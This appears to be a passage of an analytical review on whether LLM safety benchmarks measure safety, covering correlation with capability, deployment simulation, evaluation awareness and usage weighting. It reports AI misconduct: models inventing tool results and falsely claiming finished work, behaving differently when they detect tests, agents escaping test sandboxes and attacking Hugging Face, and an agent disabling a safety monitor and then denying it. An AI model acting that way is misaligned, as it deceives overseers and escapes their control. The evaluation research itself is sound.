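WMDP's safety score falls as models improve, so nobody could use it to pass off a bigger model as a safer one, and Ren and colleagues consider it safe from safetywashing. But the correlation of −0.88 is as strong as any in the table, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard WMDP hardly distinguishes hazardous knowledge from general ability. Desai and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of WMDP's 1,000 questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. A low score can therefore mean that a model doesn't know the dangerous facts or that it refused to give them.

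With only 26 models, the weaker correlations are imprecise. The correlation of −0.37 for ambiguous BBQ questions is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.7 to 0. The models also ranged from a chatbot with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. A benchmark's scores can track capability across that range and still detect real differences in safety training among the best models, which are more similar to one another.

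Later evidence supports part of the finding. HELM had classified TruthfulQA as a knowledge test, so Desai and colleagues grouped it with knowledge benchmarks, and a single-trait model fitted that group almost perfectly. Their refusal and over-refusal tests were distinct from capability, as the jailbreak tests were for Ren and colleagues. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other safety tests, but only by 0.04 on average. This is weaker evidence of safetywashing than the individual cases of TruthfulQA and BBQ.

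### Separating general ability from a benchmark's own quirks

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2026) argues that the first principal component is a crude measure of general ability. It treats all variation in the scores as shared, so it makes no allowance for errors specific to one benchmark, such as odd instructions or wrong answer keys. Kearns adds that the component mostly reflects model size. Factor analysis allows each benchmark its own error, but it does not account for model size, so its main factor also tends to track size. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, the factor that explained the most variation had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count.

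Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. In it, a language model's size influences its capabilities, which influence its scores, and each benchmark has its own error term. Kearns fitted it to 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. It fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. Its capability estimates also predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than estimates from principal components did.

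These are all capability tests, and Kearns warns that the model doesn't establish causes. Size may also explain less about refusal, since developers train that behaviour separately. Still, a safety researcher can borrow the idea by removing general ability before asking whether two tests agree. A partial correlation does this for tests *A* and *B* and a capability score *C*:

partial correlation = (*r*AB − *r*AC × *r*BC) / √[(1 − *r*AC²)(1 − *r*BC²)]

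Suppose two safety tests correlate 0.60 with each other and 0.75 each with capability. Their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is 0.09, so they have almost nothing in common beyond general ability. If two refusal tests correlate 0.50 with each other and 0.20 each with capability, their partial correlation is 0.48. The refusal tests therefore have stronger convergent evidence, despite their lower raw correlation. Desai and colleagues suggest a similar correction for their own data but leave it to future work, so their results don't show how much agreement between safety tests would remain after it.

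### Weak agreement and real links with ability

Two tests of the same behaviour may agree weakly because the label covers several things, so weak agreement doesn't prove that either test is bad. Desai and colleagues use "unsafe behaviour" for both WMDP's questions on hazardous knowledge and tests of whether a model echoes the user's opinions. Their "bias" label covers Discrim-Eval, which penalises unequal treatment, and a test that rewards treating groups differently when the situation calls for it. A model that treats everyone identically would do well on the first and badly on the second. Desai and colleagues accept that weak correlations may reflect the nature of a safety concept rather than poor measurement.

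Two tests of the same trait can also correlate weakly because they are imprecise. The highest correlation to expect between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If one has a reliability of 0.9 and the other 0.5, the maximum is 0.67, so an observed correlation of 0.60 would be close to that maximum. This is why Campbell and Fiske included reliabilities in their multitrait-multimethod matrix.

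Disagreement between tests is easier to interpret if an author has already defined the parts of a concept and compares tests within each part. If two tests use the same definition of over-refusal, different formats and enough items to be reliable, but still rank models differently, at least one of them measures something else. This comparison doesn't work for "safety" as a whole, because nobody has said which of its parts should correlate.

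Capability can also have a real effect on safety scores. A model needs skill to notice that five innocent questions add up to a plan for fraud, so more capable models should do better on a sound test of multi-step refusal. Skill can also make a model more dangerous. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 may do worse on safety than the much older GPT-2 because it can help design a weapon and GPT-2 can't. Removing general ability from the scores, as in the partial correlation, would remove these real effects along with the spurious ones.

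Whether a safety benchmark's correlation with general capability matters depends on the claim. A hospital that wants a model to give correct drug doses doesn't care whether the accuracy comes from safety training or from size. A developer that credits its safety research for the improvement needs to separate the two, as does a funder deciding whether to pay for more of that research. Ren and colleagues recommend that the correlation with capability be reported for every new safety benchmark, and that developers claim progress in safety only when it exceeds what general improvement would bring.

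Altering one copy of a model is the kind of experiment that Borsboom's account of validity calls for. It can also show that general ability isn't the whole explanation, provided the copies' capability scores stay the same. Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule of comparing safety methods only within one model would last, since developers can raise a popular score by building a more capable model. They prefer measures that already control for capability, such as calibration error instead of the Brier score.

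## Whether scores predict behaviour in use

Two refusal benchmarks can rank models in the same order and both be wrong about how those models treat users. Checking this requires comparing the scores with the models' behaviour after release. Psychologists call the result predictive evidence because it shows whether a score forecasts something outside the test, as the employer's test with wooden blocks was meant to do.

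To test whether a refusal benchmark predicts behaviour in use, a developer would score each model before release, then check whether the models with lower scores gave more harmful answers in real conversations. Rare harms are hard to measure this way. If a model does something dangerous once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing a case. The conversations are also private, so outsiders can't count the harmful answers, and developers often replace a model within months. Academics may not even learn who uses their tests. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) quotes one benchmark author from its interviews as saying, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used."

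### Artificial prompts and real traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, tests how well two methods forecast a model's misbehaviour in use. An LLM judge counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), and the team compared each method's forecasts with those counts.

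The first method was Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Like an ordinary safety benchmark, it uses hard prompts and scores a model by its share of unsafe answers. The second method, deployment simulation, started from a random sample of conversations with the previous model. The team deleted everything after one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next reply, and used the share of bad replies as the forecast.

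Challenging Prompts covers nine kinds of disallowed content. The rate of each kind rose or fell with each of the three model changes, giving 27 changes to predict. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly for 16 of them, and the simulation for 20. Of the 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly for seven, about as many as expected by chance, and the simulation for 12.

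Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. Every model scored 0% unsafe on those prompts, so the test was saturated and predicted no change, while the rate in real use changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. Some of those rates are based on only a handful of cases. Without these three ties, the hard prompts would have been right seven times out of ten.

The table shows some of the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

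| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

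The first forecast is impressive because it anticipated that the rate would triple. The last, for a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking, is wrong by a factor of 21. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team found afterwards that a simulation would have revealed it before release. The method can therefore reveal a new problem and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common it will be.

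Across three releases, the forecasts correlated 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, probably in large part because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of all 20 categories, but among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, it was more accurate in eight.

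Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts in advance, revised their method after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes, and later corrected an error that had weakened the hard-prompt forecast. After the correction, the simulation's advantage over the hard prompts was barely significant (p = 0.047), and they don't present it as confirmed. The same judge scored both the simulated and the real replies, so agreement between the two sets of scores doesn't show that the judge was right about either.

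The rate that a forecast had to predict was not stable. In the typical category, it varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted its systems while the model was in use.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would behave better.

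### Single messages and work with tools

Most safety benchmarks use single messages. Others test agents, which are models that act through software tools, but usually in simplified surroundings. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counted 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour. In 34 the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system, and in 26 it has only a restricted set of tools. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues recommend increasing a test's ecological validity, its resemblance to real conditions.

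Williams and colleagues measured how much differences between the test environment and real use matter. They had GPT-5.4 answer requests from its own real conversations again in the test environment, then compared its behaviour there with its behaviour in use. The model and the requests were the same, so any gap beyond chance came from the environment. These gaps caused the largest forecasting errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

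They then tried to build a better copy, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. An unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. A judge model saw the real ending of a task beside a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. However, the judge and the simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they may overlook the same flaws.

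Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Yu and colleagues had suggested treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment, but that would be wrong for these tests.

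The finding benefits OpenAI, where Hsu and Arnesen work, because it implies that the company's models are safer than they look. The finding also depends on real situations being as hard as those in the test. If the test's obstacles were more tempting to ignore, the scores would differ even if the models behaved consistently.

### What a model says and what it does

Some benchmarks test how a model judges conduct, and evaluators may take its answers as a sign of how it would act. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) allows a rough check of this. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' work and decides whether each is safe. In AgentHarm, the model itself receives harmful tasks and tools to carry them out. Across 18 models, the share of harmless records that a model judged harmless had a rank correlation of 0.02 with its safety on AgentHarm.

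With so few models, the true correlation could be between about −0.45 and 0.48. The correlation among the first seven models was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between judging well and acting well, but this pattern did not hold in the larger sample. The R-Judge figure also measures only half of good judgement, because a model that calls every record harmless gets a perfect score. The result is a reason not to infer how a model acts from how well it judges, but it can't show that the two are unrelated.

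Models also misreport their own actions. In real use, GPT-5.4 claimed to have finished work that it hadn't in about 259 of every 100,000 replies, and it misstated or invented tool results in about 207. These rates are low, but a benchmark that relies on the model's own report would count each case as a success. Evaluators should score an agent from a log of its actions, not from its own report.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

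Benchmark prompts rarely resemble what real users write, so a model may recognise that it is being tested. If it behaves differently as a result, its score reflects only its behaviour under test. This threat to validity is called evaluation awareness.

Williams and colleagues studied GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read complete records and guessed whether each came from a test. One monitor searched the tested model's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. Another looked for reasoning about how someone would check its work, which the researchers call metagaming.

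| Measure | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning says it is being evaluated (alignment tests only) | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning considers how its work will be checked | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The 5.38% includes users who were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, because the prompts came from real users.

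Models can become more aware during training that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported an experimental training run in which the share of test answers whose reasoning mentioned an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. This was a single run, so the size of the increase may not be typical.

Suppose a model passes 90% of items when it doesn't suspect a test and all of them when it does. If it suspects a test on 2% of items, it scores 90.2%, and if it suspects one on 20.6%, it scores 92.1%. A developer would see an improvement of almost two points although the model's behaviour towards unsuspecting users hadn't changed. If the model also recognises some tests without writing that it does, the distortion is larger.

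Dropping the answers that mention a test doesn't solve the problem, because those answers may come from the crudest prompts, which are also the easiest to refuse. The score would then be based on a different mix of items.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring evaluation awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A developer who reports low awareness therefore has to say which measure it used. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

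### Whether awareness changes scores

Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the agents about the task. Saying that it was an evaluation made no significant difference to the scores, but telling the agents a correct or an incorrect objective shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use also guessed the objective wrongly most often.

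Unchanged scores do not show that awareness alone is harmless. If agents already recognise nearly every test, as the detector results for GPT-5.2 suggest, telling them that they are being tested gives them no new information, and their scores would stay the same even if awareness had a large effect. A better comparison would start from tests that the agents mistake for real work.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) tests how a model's view of its situation affects its compliance. For each of 52 adversarial prompts, it starts from an answer whose reasoning shows no awareness of being tested, replaces one sentence of that reasoning with a short statement about the situation, and generates 50 new continuations. This gives 2,600 answers to the same prompts for each statement. The paper finds that compliance depends on whether the model takes the prompt for a test of capabilities. A model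 has a reason to answer if it thinks the test is of its chemistry knowledge, but a reason to refuse if it thinks the test is of its caution.

Both studies suggest that evaluators should record whether a model recognises a test and what it takes the test to be about. Awareness of being tested doesn't shift scores in a consistent direction, so readers can't correct for it by subtracting a few points.

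### Weighting scores by real requests

Even a score free of awareness treats each kind of request as equally common unless someone adds weights. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how often real users make such requests:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, using refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024 and shares from WildChat. The table converts their figures to queries per 100,000.

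| Category | Real queries | Refusal rate in the main text | Printed result | Recomputed | Recomputed with the appendix's refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 50 | 0.978 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 140 | 0.951 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 790 | 0.806 | 1,150 | 153 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 5,930 | 0.848 | 120 | 901 | 1,150 |

Two printed results don't match the formula. Violence should be 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 0.0015, and sexual content should be 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 0.009. The appendix lists the two refusal rates the other way round. With those rates, the formula gives exactly the printed results, but the result for violence is in the sexual content row and vice versa. The main text therefore names violence as the largest exposure, although sexual content is the largest with either set of refusal rates.

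The formula assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses AIR-Bench's, most of which a language model wrote. It counts every answer short of a full refusal as harmful, including those that AIR-Bench's scorer marks as ambiguous. It also assumes that "sexual content" means the same thing in AIR-Bench and WildChat, and that the model's users resemble WildChat's. Finally, it assumes that refusals don't change what users do, although users may rephrase a refused request or leave.

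OpenAI's judge found disallowed sexual content in 53 to 110 of every 100,000 GPT-5-series replies, less than a tenth of the 1,150 the formula gives for Claude 3 Haiku. For hate, the judge found 11 to 39, more than the formula's 7. The models, years and definitions all differ, so this comparison isn't a test of the formula, but it supports using the formula's results only as orders of magnitude, as Yu and colleagues intend.

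Frequency also doesn't measure severity, so they extend the formula to estimate financial losses. To estimate a platform's annual loss from copyright lawsuits, they multiply its 3.6 million queries a year by a 0.6% failure rate, a 1% share of relevant queries, a 0.2% chance of a lawsuit and damages of $31,591, which gives about $10,000. The damages figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, which understates the expected loss because a few awards are very large. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution, the expected award is about 13 times as high, and the annual loss exceeds $100,000.

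Weighting by use can also change what a score describes. In a benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave substandard answers in 12.5% of suicide-attempt scenarios. The estimated burden of harm was 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol because its assumed market share was 59%, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Per conversation, the burden was about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. A public health agency might reasonably worry more about GPT-5.6 Sol, but the figure per conversation is more useful to a parent choosing between the two.

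### Test results and events in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote a test based on the incident afterwards, too late to warn of the attack. It measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did.

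Other tests gave conflicting results on whether Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated unauthorised attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its results show, and Transformer reported concern that Astra might be behaving well in order to pass.

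In October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safeguard during real work inside OpenAI and then denied it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). This is compatible with the score of 0%, because the test covered a different situation. A clean record on a limited number of runs also can't rule out rare failures, and agents in daily use carry out far more tasks than a test contains.

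In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of internal test results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes misreported its actions and tended to exceed the scope of its tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it tells users about its work. The press accounts give no scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't judge how close the decision was.

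The decision may have been right, but because of it nobody will learn how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved with the public. If developers release only models that score well, the released models will have similar scores, and a real link between scores and behaviour in use will be harder to detect. Employers have the same problem when they hire only the applicants with the best test scores, since they never see how the others would have worked.
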